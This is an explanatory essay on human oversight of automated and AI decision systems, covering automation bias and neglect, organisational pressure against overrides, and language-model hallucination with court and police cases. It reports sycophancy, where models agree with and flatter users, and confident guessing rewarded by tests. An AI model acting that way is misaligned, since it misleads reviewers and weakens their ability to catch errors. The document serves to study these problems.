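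Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not demonstrate it in a deployed system. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions, including whether people approve an output. A tired overseer may approve a plan because its summary reads well. If the developers count that approval as a success, training will favour plans that are easy to approve, and later overseers will have even less reason to look closely.

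Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, partly because agents are changing too quickly. They also argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is under way. This distinction is sound, but their evidence for lasting harm is thin. It includes self-reports and early brain recordings of people writing essays with language models, neither of which is strong evidence of the effects on caseworkers after five years.

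They partly accept a second objection, that better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem. They say better tools would help, but reading an explanation takes the same attention that long sessions exhaust, and no interface can stop an employer from scheduling those sessions. The third objection is that agents will become reliable enough to need no oversight. They respond that nobody has yet demonstrated this, and that training on users' preferences may not achieve it because users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when those encourage overreliance. This is a good reason not to treat user approval as proof of reliability, but there could still be other proof, such as a long record of independently checked decisions.

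### When refusing costs more than agreeing

Operators sometimes refuse to use automation when refusing is easy. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Most organisations can make refusal hard without having a manager present.

An organisation can make disagreement harder by requiring reasons only for overrides. If a claims reviewer can approve a recommendation with a click but must write a 15-minute justification to depart from it, each override takes up the time for about seven other claims. There are good reasons to ask for a justification, since reviewers can be mistaken, prejudiced or inclined to favour a friend. But when approvals don't need one, the rule also discourages correct overrides.

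Blame can have a larger effect than time. Suppose a reviewer faces a penalty *a* for a mistaken override and *b* for a mistaken approval, and believes that the recommendation is wrong with probability *p*. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame will override only if *p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *a*, or equivalently if *p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*). With equal penalties, the threshold is 50%. If the penalty for a mistaken override is ten times as large, because the software takes most of the blame for a mistaken approval, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%. A reviewer who is 80% sure that a recommended refusal is wrong would then approve it anyway.

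The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes real cases of such pressure in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

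Performance targets can have the same effect even when no rule forbids overriding the system. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. According to the EDPS, employees were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without doing so properly, partly because their targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

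Reviewers may also have no authority to change anything. In 2020, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS reports that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Mandates to use AI are a milder form of pressure. He et al. mention that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, fired engineers who did not adopt AI coding tools. Engineers under such a rule must use the tool, but they can still reject its code. They are fully forced to depend on it when their employer also sets an output target that leaves no time to read the code, or penalises them for rejecting it.

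Removing formal penalties may not be enough. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. They could override the system, but apparently used that discretion to do what they thought the employer wanted.

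### When dependence is reasonable

Some of these pressures may do more good than harm. Suppose the claims office's staff used to get 5% of claims wrong by hand, or 100 in 2,000, and the system gets 40 wrong. Suppose also that reviewers, after two minutes with each claim, override 60 recommendations and are right about 20 of them. They remove 20 errors and add 40, which leaves 60 errors. Claimants would have been better off if the reviewers had accepted every recommendation. When all errors are equally harmful, overrides help only if more than half of them are correct, and hurried people with fading skills may not be right that often.

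So a manager who discourages overrides is not necessarily covering up for a bad system. The EDPS rejects the assumption that a person and a machine together always do better than either alone. It also warns against using human review to excuse a defective system. The same figures support that warning, because a review that catches 4 errors in 40 cannot make up for a system that is wrong too often.

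Depending on the system is reasonable only if it does better than staff on the cases it actually receives, and its average may hide a group of cases where it does worse. Of the system's 40 errors, 30 might fall among 100 unusual claims, such as those for historic houses, and only 10 among the other 1,900. Staff who get 5% of both kinds wrong would make 5 errors on the unusual claims and 95 on the rest. The system makes fewer errors overall, but people with unusual claims are six times as likely to get a wrong decision from it as from staff. If the office can recognise these claims in advance, it should send them to staff and rely on the system for the rest, which would result in only 15 errors.

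The severity of errors also matters, because a system that makes fewer of them can still do more damage. Wrongly refusing to rebuild a family's home is worse than wrongly paying for a bicycle. People who receive a wrong decision need a way to get it corrected by someone with the time and authority to do so, because the reviewer who approved it probably had neither. The organisation also needs a plan for when the system is unavailable. A claims office could postpone its decisions, but an emergency department would need staff who can still work without the software.

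Finally, someone has to keep testing the system against correct answers obtained independently, and against people who are still good at the task. If the Polish doctors' unaided detection rate really fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital that then compared its software with them would find that the software's advantage had grown by 6 percentage points, even though the software had not improved.

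## Why people accept wrong recommendations they could have checked

The reviewers in the claims office missed most errors because they had two minutes per claim. Even with enough time and a complete file, some of them would approve wrong recommendations, partly because of automation bias, in which operators substitute the machine's output for their own judgement.

Much of the early evidence came from aviation research. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and people who had it did worse at monitoring than people who didn't. They missed events that the aid failed to announce, and they followed its advice even when their training and other, always accurate instruments contradicted it.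 Those instruments were available throughout, so the participants didn't have to depend on the aid.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that both experts and beginners show the bias. Attention is central to their explanation. When people have several tasks to do at once, they watch the automated one less because it usually needs no help.

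A reviewer in the claims office might open a file and first read the recommendation "refuse: flood damage excluded". The reviewer then looks at the photographs of the wet cellar and skips those of the broken roof. They are now judging whether a refusal seems reasonable, which is easier than working out the right decision. A phone call to the repair shop could settle the matter, but it takes effort, and the recommendation is probably right anyway.

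### Looking less

Eye-tracking can show whether people really look less. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 10 readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, from the breast screening programme of the NHS, Britain's public health service. Each read 60 mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, read the same 60 with software that marked suspicious regions. The researchers chose the cases so that the software was wrong on nearly half of them, with 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms.

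Without the software, the median reader caught 10 of the 14 cancers that the software missed (71%). With it, the median fell to between 5 and 6 (39%). The images were the same, and the readers evidently had the skill to find these cancers.

On these cases, the readers' eyes also rested on about 6% fewer spots per second (0.44 compared with 0.47). That drop seems too small to explain why cancer detections fell by nearly half. Some readers probably looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

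The false alarms make the experiment harder to interpret. If readers had simply obeyed the marks, they would have cleared fewer healthy women with the software than without it, but the median reader cleared more (39% of the 14, up from 21%). Readers may have become less willing in the second round to recall anyone for further tests, whatever the software displayed. That would produce both results, and the design cannot rule it out because everyone read without the software first. Results for the 26 cancers that the software marked correctly would help test this explanation, since a general reluctance to recall women should have lowered detection there too.

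### Starting from the machine's answer

A recommendation can also act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 420 people online to answer questions that required specialist knowledge, fact-finding, reading long texts or spotting deception. The researchers selected the questions on which the language model GPT-5-mini was least confident. For these, participants saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, before answering.

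On the 122 questions used for the final test, seeing the model's answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, and by 5.3 points, which chance could explain, on questions it had answered incorrectly. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. On tedious questions, some used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of working through the text.

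These percentages correspond to about 8 more correct answers on the 46 questions the model got right and 4 more on the 76 it got wrong. These numbers are too small to establish much about the difference between the two groups of questions, but they suggest that people gained little from the model's answers where they most needed to disagree with it. On average, wrong answers did not make people less accurate, a milder result than in the mammography experiment. The participants were not experts, and GPT-5-mini is much weaker than the best current models.

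### When a check is worth its cost

Skipping a check is sometimes reasonable. A check pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance, in the operator's opinion, that the recommendation is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss that the operator would avoid by correcting it, and *c* is the cost of checking.

A reviewer may accept a recommendation unchecked because checking would cost more than it is expected to save, not out of laziness or credulity. Suppose a claims reviewer believes that 2% of recommendations are wrong. Each error costs $500, and a quick check would catch half of the errors but take $10 worth of the reviewer's time. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 = $5, which is half the cost of the check. Checking would be worthwhile only if the reviewer thought the chance of an error was above 4%.

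The calculation changes if the reviewer bears only a small part of the loss. Suppose a wrong refusal costs the claimant $5,000, and the reviewer bears the equivalent of a tenth of that through complaints and reprimands. If the whole loss is counted, the check is worth $50 and takes $10 of effort, so it should go ahead. But the check is worth only $5 to the reviewer, who bears all $10 of the effort, so skipping it is rational for the reviewer even though it is bad for the claimant.

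The same rule can cancel out an improvement in the system. In an office with enough staff to check all 2,000 claims, reviewers check every one if 5% of the recommendations are wrong. They catch half of the 100 errors and miss 50. If an update lowers the error rate to 3%, checking costs more than it saves, so reviewers stop and all 60 errors go through. At $500 each, the 10 extra errors cost $5,000 while the skipped checks save $20,000, so the office is $15,000 better off. But if each error really costs a claimant $5,000, the extra errors cost $50,000, which is more than the skipped checks save, and the update has made the overall result worse.

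People rarely do this arithmetic, and their estimate of *p* may be poor. An operator who stops checking also stops finding errors, and may conclude that there are none. The chance that a check succeeds, *d*, can also be low. Xu and colleagues had participants answer the wider set of questions without help. The model was wrong on about 31% of the questions, but the model was wrong and the participants were right on only 8.9% of them, so the participants' own answers would have exposed fewer than a third of the model's errors.

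### Teachers with the answers in front of them

If people accepted wrong recommendations only because checking takes time and effort, they would correct nearly every error they could see at a glance. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers and a list showing which were correct. The exercise came with a grade of 5 out of 10, and the researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given it and others that an algorithm had. The teachers then gave their own grade.

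The grade was always wrong by three points, and a teacher could find the error just by counting the correct answers. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2.

Teachers who saw the harsh grade from a colleague ended up an average of 1.38 points away from the fair grade, and those who saw it from an algorithm ended up 1.58 points away. The gap was 0.20 points, or about 14% of the colleague figure. Adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as age and experience, widened it to 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%. With the lenient grade, the distances were 1.93 points for the colleague and 1.81 for the algorithm, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

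The main result is the effect of the AI label, but seeing any grade at all may have had a larger effect. Even teachers who thought a colleague had made the mistake left almost half of a three-point error in place on average. Because no group marked the work without seeing a grade, the results can't separate anchoring from ordinary disagreement about marking. Still, people can be lax about checking each other's work as well as a machine's.

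It is less clear why the label mattered only for harsh grades. Megalokonomou's explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* is that "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The teachers rated the grader's ability after giving their own grade, and the researchers' statistical analysis attributes about 73% of the label's effect to these ratings. But Goulas et al. report that teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague in both versions, though the difference was smaller for harsh grades. It is hard to see how a lower opinion of the algorithm would lead teachers to defer to it more. The ratings may partly reflect how teachers explained their grades to themselves afterwards.

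The label had a clear effect on teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities and those who felt confident with technology. It had no detectable effect on the opposite groups. The researchers advise caution about these differences because the ranges of uncertainty overlap. Still, nothing in the results suggests that confidence with technology protects people from deferring to it.

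*L* in the formula was close to zero for the teachers, because no real student was waiting for the grade and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. Teachers might count more carefully when a parent could complain, but they would also have to mark the answers themselves, which takes much longer than reading a list.

### Nurses and a red bar

In a hospital, the operator often has good evidence on the same screen as the recommendation. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) tested what happens when the two conflict. In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each monitored 10 patients remotely and rated their concern about each one from 0 to 10. They always saw the patients' vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw a predicted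 probability of an emergency, notes that pointed out the relevant data, both or neither.

According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, and the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. These figures measure how well the concern ratings matched the patients' condition, not the share of patients who would have received the wrong care. The notes had little effect even when they contradicted the prediction, in line with the experiments on explanations described earlier. Rayo thought the solid red bar showing the prediction had overwhelmed everything else.

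The tool could still be worth having, even though its worst predictions did more harm than its good ones did good. If every prediction were either that good or that bad, and the percentages are comparable, the tool would help on average as long as no more than about a third of its predictions were bad. But a benefit on average would not help a patient whose nurse saw a low bar and stopped worrying. Most participants were students, and nurses with 20 years on a ward might trust the vital signs more, although the analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience.

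### Radiologists who barely moved

Other researchers have found that experts give AI too little weight. For example, in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays, sometimes with the patient's clinical history, an AI model's disease probabilities, or both. The researchers judged every reading against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

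By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying its predictions. The average distance between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The clinical history, which the AI had never seen, reduced their errors by 4.0%.

To find out why, the researchers estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. In simplified form, their equation is

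log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI evidence) + *w* × log(own odds)

The AI evidence is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds of disease. Someone who weighs both sources correctly gives the AI evidence a weight (*b*) of 1 and their own view a weight (*w*) of 1. In the version of the model that fitted the data best, the radiologists had *b* = 0.26 and *w* = 0.88, so they gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved and their own view nearly full weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

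Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI provides independent evidence that should multiply those odds by 8. The odds should rise to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist arrives at only 34%.

Underweighting the AI's predictions cannot be the whole explanation, because giving them even a little weight would have made the radiologists slightly more accurate. The radiologists also seem to have counted the same evidence twice. Their estimates and the AI's are based on the same X-ray, so if a faint shadow affects both, the AI's prediction partly repeats what the radiologist has already taken into account. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

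As a result, the AI helped radiologists in some cases and hurt them in others, and the effects roughly cancelled out. Radiologists did better when the AI predicted with high confidence that there was no disease, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped when they were unsure themselves, but hurt when they had been confident, usually correctly, that the patient was healthy.

Neither laziness nor distrust explains this well. Readings took about 4% longer with the AI than without it, and radiologists who were offered a bonus for accuracy did not use the AI significantly better. All the radiologists had seen 50 examples of its output and figures on its performance before starting, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate. The standard for accuracy was the specialists' combined opinion, which is not the ground truth, but the results held up when the researchers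 defined the standard in several other ways.

### Danish doctors and the dipstick

Experts might be slow to change their minds whatever the source of new evidence. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, separated this from a reluctance to use AI. They surveyed 372 Danish primary care doctors, from about a fifth of the country's clinics, using descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The doctors made a diagnosis and a treatment decision, received one more piece of information, and then answered again. Some learned that the information was an AI prediction, and others that it was the result of a dipstick, a common urine test. Both were equally accurate.

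Doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to an equally accurate dipstick result. If a dipstick result raised a doctor's estimate from 30% to 60%, the AI's prediction would raise it to about 48%. Roughly a third of the doctors largely ignored the AI. These doctors worked in clinics that used less technology than others, but they practised and prescribed much like their colleagues.

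The doctors who did use the AI also made mistakes. They treated positive and negative predictions as equally informative, although the two were not, and like the radiologists, they counted overlapping evidence twice. According to Huang and colleagues, these mistakes led to more antibiotic prescriptions. Doctors can therefore give a prediction too little weight on average and still make worse treatment decisions than they should.

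### How people can rely too much and too little

Earlier studies had found mixed results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The AI systems in those experiments are now old, so the averages may not apply to current ones. But Xu and colleagues found something similar in 2026. Even when they used people's answers only where these looked more trustworthy than the model's, accuracy rose from 68.9% to just 69.3%.

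Much of the apparent conflict between the findings comes from differences in how researchers measure reliance. Experiments on automation bias usually test how people respond when the machine is wrong, whereas Agarwal and colleagues estimated the average weight radiologists gave the AI across all their cases. The same person can accept wrong recommendations and still give the AI too little weight on average.

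Suppose a reviewer working alone would give a valid claim a 70% chance of being valid, and always moves 30% of the way towards the system's estimate. The reviewer then rises to 76% if the system correctly gives 90%, and drops to 52% if it wrongly gives 10%. If the system is right 98% of the time, rising only to 76% is underreliance, because the reviewer should give such a system more weight. The drop to 52% looks like automation bias, because a wrong output has lowered a sound estimate by 18 points.

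The results also differ because the studies used different kinds of cases. Every grade in the Greek experiment was wrong, and the software was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms. An experiment in which the machine is always wrong cannot detect underreliance, because ignoring the machine is always correct. The radiologists, however, saw ordinary cases from a hospital's records, where the AI was fairly accurate and usually worth following.

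How much people trust an AI also depends on what they compare it with. The Greek teachers gave an algorithm's harsh grade more weight than a colleague's, while the Danish doctors gave an AI prediction less weight than a test they had used for years. A colleague's opinion is easy to doubt, but a familiar test has a long record, and most doctors will have learned how far to trust it.

People may also search less and still trust what they find too much. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, but they also gave its predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated the precision of their own judgement. In the claims office, a reviewer might skim a file because the system is confident, form an impression from two photographs,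 and trust that impression too much. The reviewer would then miss some errors by not checking and introduce others by overriding correct recommendations.

Averages also hide differences between people. In the radiology experiment, the radiologists varied widely in how much weight they gave the AI, and 48% of them improved with it. If one reviewer in an office approves everything the system recommends and another ignores it, their average reliance could still look about right.

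Telling everyone to trust the system less is therefore a poor response to automation bias. If the reviewer with the valid claim moved only 10% of the way towards the system's estimate, a wrong output would lower the reviewer's estimate to 64% instead of 52%, a gain of 12 points. A correct output would raise it to only 72% instead of 76%, a loss of 4 points. Over 100 such claims, 98 with correct outputs and 2 with wrong ones, the reviewer would gain a total of 24 points and lose 392.

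## Why language models' errors look like correct answers

People who check documents look for signs of error, such as a misspelt name, a missing date or a sum that does not add up. A language model's errors often show none of these. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are valid dates in the requested format, but his birthday is in the autumn.

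### Facts without a pattern

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, so that its output resembles that text. Kalai and colleagues argue that this stage would produce errors even if every sentence in the text were true. They compare writing true statements with an easier task, sorting statements into true and false. Any model that generates text can also do the sorting, because one can count a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the model sorts badly, it must also write false statements, and roughly

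rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes

The full formula subtracts two corrections, which are small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities are roughly accurate.

Sorting correct answers from incorrect ones is easy when there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling. Birthdays have no such pattern, since a person's name doesn't indicate the date. If a birthday is missing from the training text, the rate of sorting mistakes is close to one half, and nearly every date the model produces will be wrong.

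Researchers can estimate the number of such gaps from the number of facts that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts appear only once, many others probably never appear. By this reasoning, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage. It will rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many texts mention it.

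Language models' errors look right partly because models are very good at learning patterns that recur millions of times, such as the format of a date, the layout of a legal citation or the tone of an insurance letter. The particular date, case or clause may follow no pattern, so a model can produce a perfectly formatted citation to a case that does not exist.

Some errors have other causes, and better models can remove them. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because models process text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Models also repeat mistakes from their training text.

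Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, contrary to a common claim. A program that used only a list of known answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Developers could therefore use the second stage of training, when they refine a model's behaviour, to teach it to reply "I don't know" when it lacks an answer.

### Tests that reward guessing

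One reason they have not fully done so, according to Kalai and colleagues, is how they measure progress. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten widely used tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first replies "I don't know" to the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 right. The second model scores 70 and the first 60, although the second also gives 30 wrong answers. A developer who chooses by score will therefore choose the second model, even though an office should trust it less.

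Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before answering, and setting the penalty to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model whose chance of being right is *p* can then expect a score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2 at one point, which appears to be a slip.) A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. Under this rule, the cautious model in the example still scores 60, but the guessing model drops to 70 − 90 = −20.

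The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show how much of the remaining hallucination comes from tests. Training on people's reactions may also contribute, since people may prefer a definite answer. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which could have changed its own training without waiting for the rest of the field to change its tests. Still, their point also applies to models that can search the web, because a test that does not penalize wrong answers rewards guessing when a search finds nothing.

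### Confidence that readers cannot see

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's 2023 results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training but less so after the second. GPT-4 is too old to indicate how well current models are calibrated, but the results show that further training to refine a model's behaviour can make its confidence less informative.

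The claims office needs confidence scores that are calibrated and that also separate likely errors from the rest. A system that attached 98% confidence to every recommendation would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help reviewers choose which ones to check. If it instead gave 1,800 recommendations a confidence of 99.9% and the other 200 a confidence of 81%, it would still be calibrated, and about 38 of the 40 errors would be among the 200. The reviewers have time to check all 200, so they would catch about 38 errors instead of 4.

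Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its answer was accurate, so some of the information reviewers need exists inside the model, but it often doesn't appear in the text. A person who half remembers a date might say "some time in autumn", but a model that is guessing tends to give an exact day, in the same tone as a well-supported answer.

Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. This used to be a reasonable shortcut because a human author usually had to know a subject to write about it in detail with references, but a language model can write this way without knowing the subject.

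An answer can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. A model's summary of an insurance policy might correctly list flood damage as excluded but omit an amendment on the last page that restores the cover. A claims reviewer who checked the exclusion clause would find that it matched the summary. To find the omission, the reviewer would have to read the rest of the policy, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

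### Counting invented references

References are useful for measuring hallucination because anyone can check whether a publication exists. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis that tested 20 models, released between mid-2024 and late 2026, for 50 flaws reported in earlier research, using the prompts that had originally revealed each flaw. Nearly half of the flaws had mostly disappeared, and the newer models invented almost no sources or none at all. The analysis has not been peer reviewed, and developers may have trained their models on some of the published prompts, so the results could be too favourable.

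Invented references have become more common in published research. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) reports on an audit of 500,000 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computer science, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. Software compared the titles of 21.6 million cited works with publication records and flagged 1,135 references in 619 papers. The share of papers with a flagged reference rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 23 per 10,000 in the first quarter of 2026. Two experts examined 400 of the flagged references and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious. The audit could not establish that AI had produced them all, and it would have missed any invented references that lacked a digital identifier.

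The same team found a higher rate in medicine and the life sciences. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*, one in 277 papers indexed in the PubMed database in early 2026 contained fabricated references, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. A larger audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026), checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025. The hallucinated citations disproportionately credited prominent scholars, which probably makes them harder to spot because readers expect to see familiar names.

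The two trends are compatible because the first analysis measures what a model produces in response to a prompt, while the audits measure what authors, reviewers and editors let through. More people now write with AI, some of them with older models, and Topaz suggested this as the likely reason for the increase. A paper published in early 2026 may also have been written a year before. None of these studies measures how often a model gets a claim, a diagnosis or a legal argument wrong, and a model that has stopped inventing sources can still misdescribe real ones.

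### Citations in court

Lawyers have passed on the same kind of error despite their duty to check for it. The first case to attract wide attention was *Mata v. Avianca* in New York, where a judge sanctioned two lawyers in June 2023 over a brief that cited invented cases. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, maintains a database of court decisions involving such material. It contained 690 cases in December 2025 (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

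The number of new cases per quarter may have peaked. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, and does not think there are that many cases, all things considered. The counts for recent quarters may still rise as more decisions come to light. The database also omits invented citations that no court noticed, so readers cannot tell from it what share judges and opposing lawyers catch.

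Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in the database in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. A lawyer can usually look a case up in a minute or two, but someone without legal training or access to a good legal database may have almost no choice but to depend on the model.

The defence lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, never checked the citations in his brief himself. He had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. When the court demanded an explanation, his reply and a later filing each contained another false citation. In February 2026 the judge found that he had acted in bad faith and entered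 a default judgment, so his client lost the case.

Looking up each case would have exposed all 14 inventions, but a lookup does not catch every kind of error. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors. About 53% were invented cases, 26% were misleading descriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Someone who only confirmed that each case existed would miss nearly half. If looking up a case takes one minute and reading a judgment takes 15, then for a brief with 60 citations the lookups take one hour and the reading takes 15 hours. As models invent fewer sources, the remaining errors will probably be mostly misleading descriptions and false quotations, which take longer to check.

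### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, West Midlands Police recommended that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv not attend a match at Aston Villa in Birmingham. The local safety advisory group, which advises on conditions for sports events, decided on the ban on 16 October. After public criticism, the group asked the police for a written report on their evidence for a new meeting on 24 October.

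The report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United, in the UEFA Europa Conference League on 9 November 2023, but there was no such match. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, investigated the force's evidence and told the Home Secretary that one interviewee had traced the statement to a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination" (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*).

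The claim included an opponent, a competition and a date, so it looked as if it had been copied from a fixture list. The officers could have disproved it in a minute by checking an actual fixture list, so they were not forced to depend on Copilot for this fact. Cooke found that some of the report's material had not passed through the force's intelligence unit, and that the force had not properly validated everything it relied on.

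It took the force months to identify the source of the match. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that the chief constable told the committee in December that the match had come from "social media scraping". In January he said that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this by letter six days later. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot, but criticised him for not finding out. The home secretary expressed no confidence in him (The Irish Times, *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief*, 2026).

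The invented match cannot have caused the ban, because it appeared in a report written about a week after the decision. But AI may still have played some part. The committee found that a police letter of 10 October, sent before the decision, contained questionable claims about disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam the year before, and that some of these claims came from an AI search.

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report and attributed only one, the West Ham match, to AI. People made many of the others. For example, the report stated that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. A reader could not have told the human mistake from the AI's, because both were precise figures or dates in an official document.

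The police evidence also contained a statement that was true but incomplete. Dutch police had said they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. They confirmed this to the committee, but explained that they were referring to the clashes between supporters and local people, not only the supporters' behaviour. Both Cooke and the committee concluded that confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits an existing view, had affected the force's assessment. People are especially likely to miss an invented fact when it fits what they already believe.

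### Agreement and overstated reports

Language models can strengthen that habit by agreeing with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models endorsed users' behaviour more often than human judges did in the same situations, and users trusted these models more than less agreeable ones. The analysis described by UA.News found that sycophancy was one of three flaws that had become stronger, and that newer models approved of users' preferences more often than older ones did.

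A model that tends to agree with its user is dangerous as a second opinion. Suppose a claims reviewer is 70% sure that a claim is invalid and asks a model that is right 90% of the time, whatever the reviewer thinks. If the model agrees, the reviewer can be about 95% sure. But if the model agrees in 95% of cases where the reviewer is right and 80% of cases where the reviewer is wrong, its agreement should raise the reviewer's confidence only to about 73%. A reviewer who can't tell which kind of model this is may feel 95% sure either way. Asking the model without mentioning a view would remove some of the problem, but a case file often reveals what the office expects.

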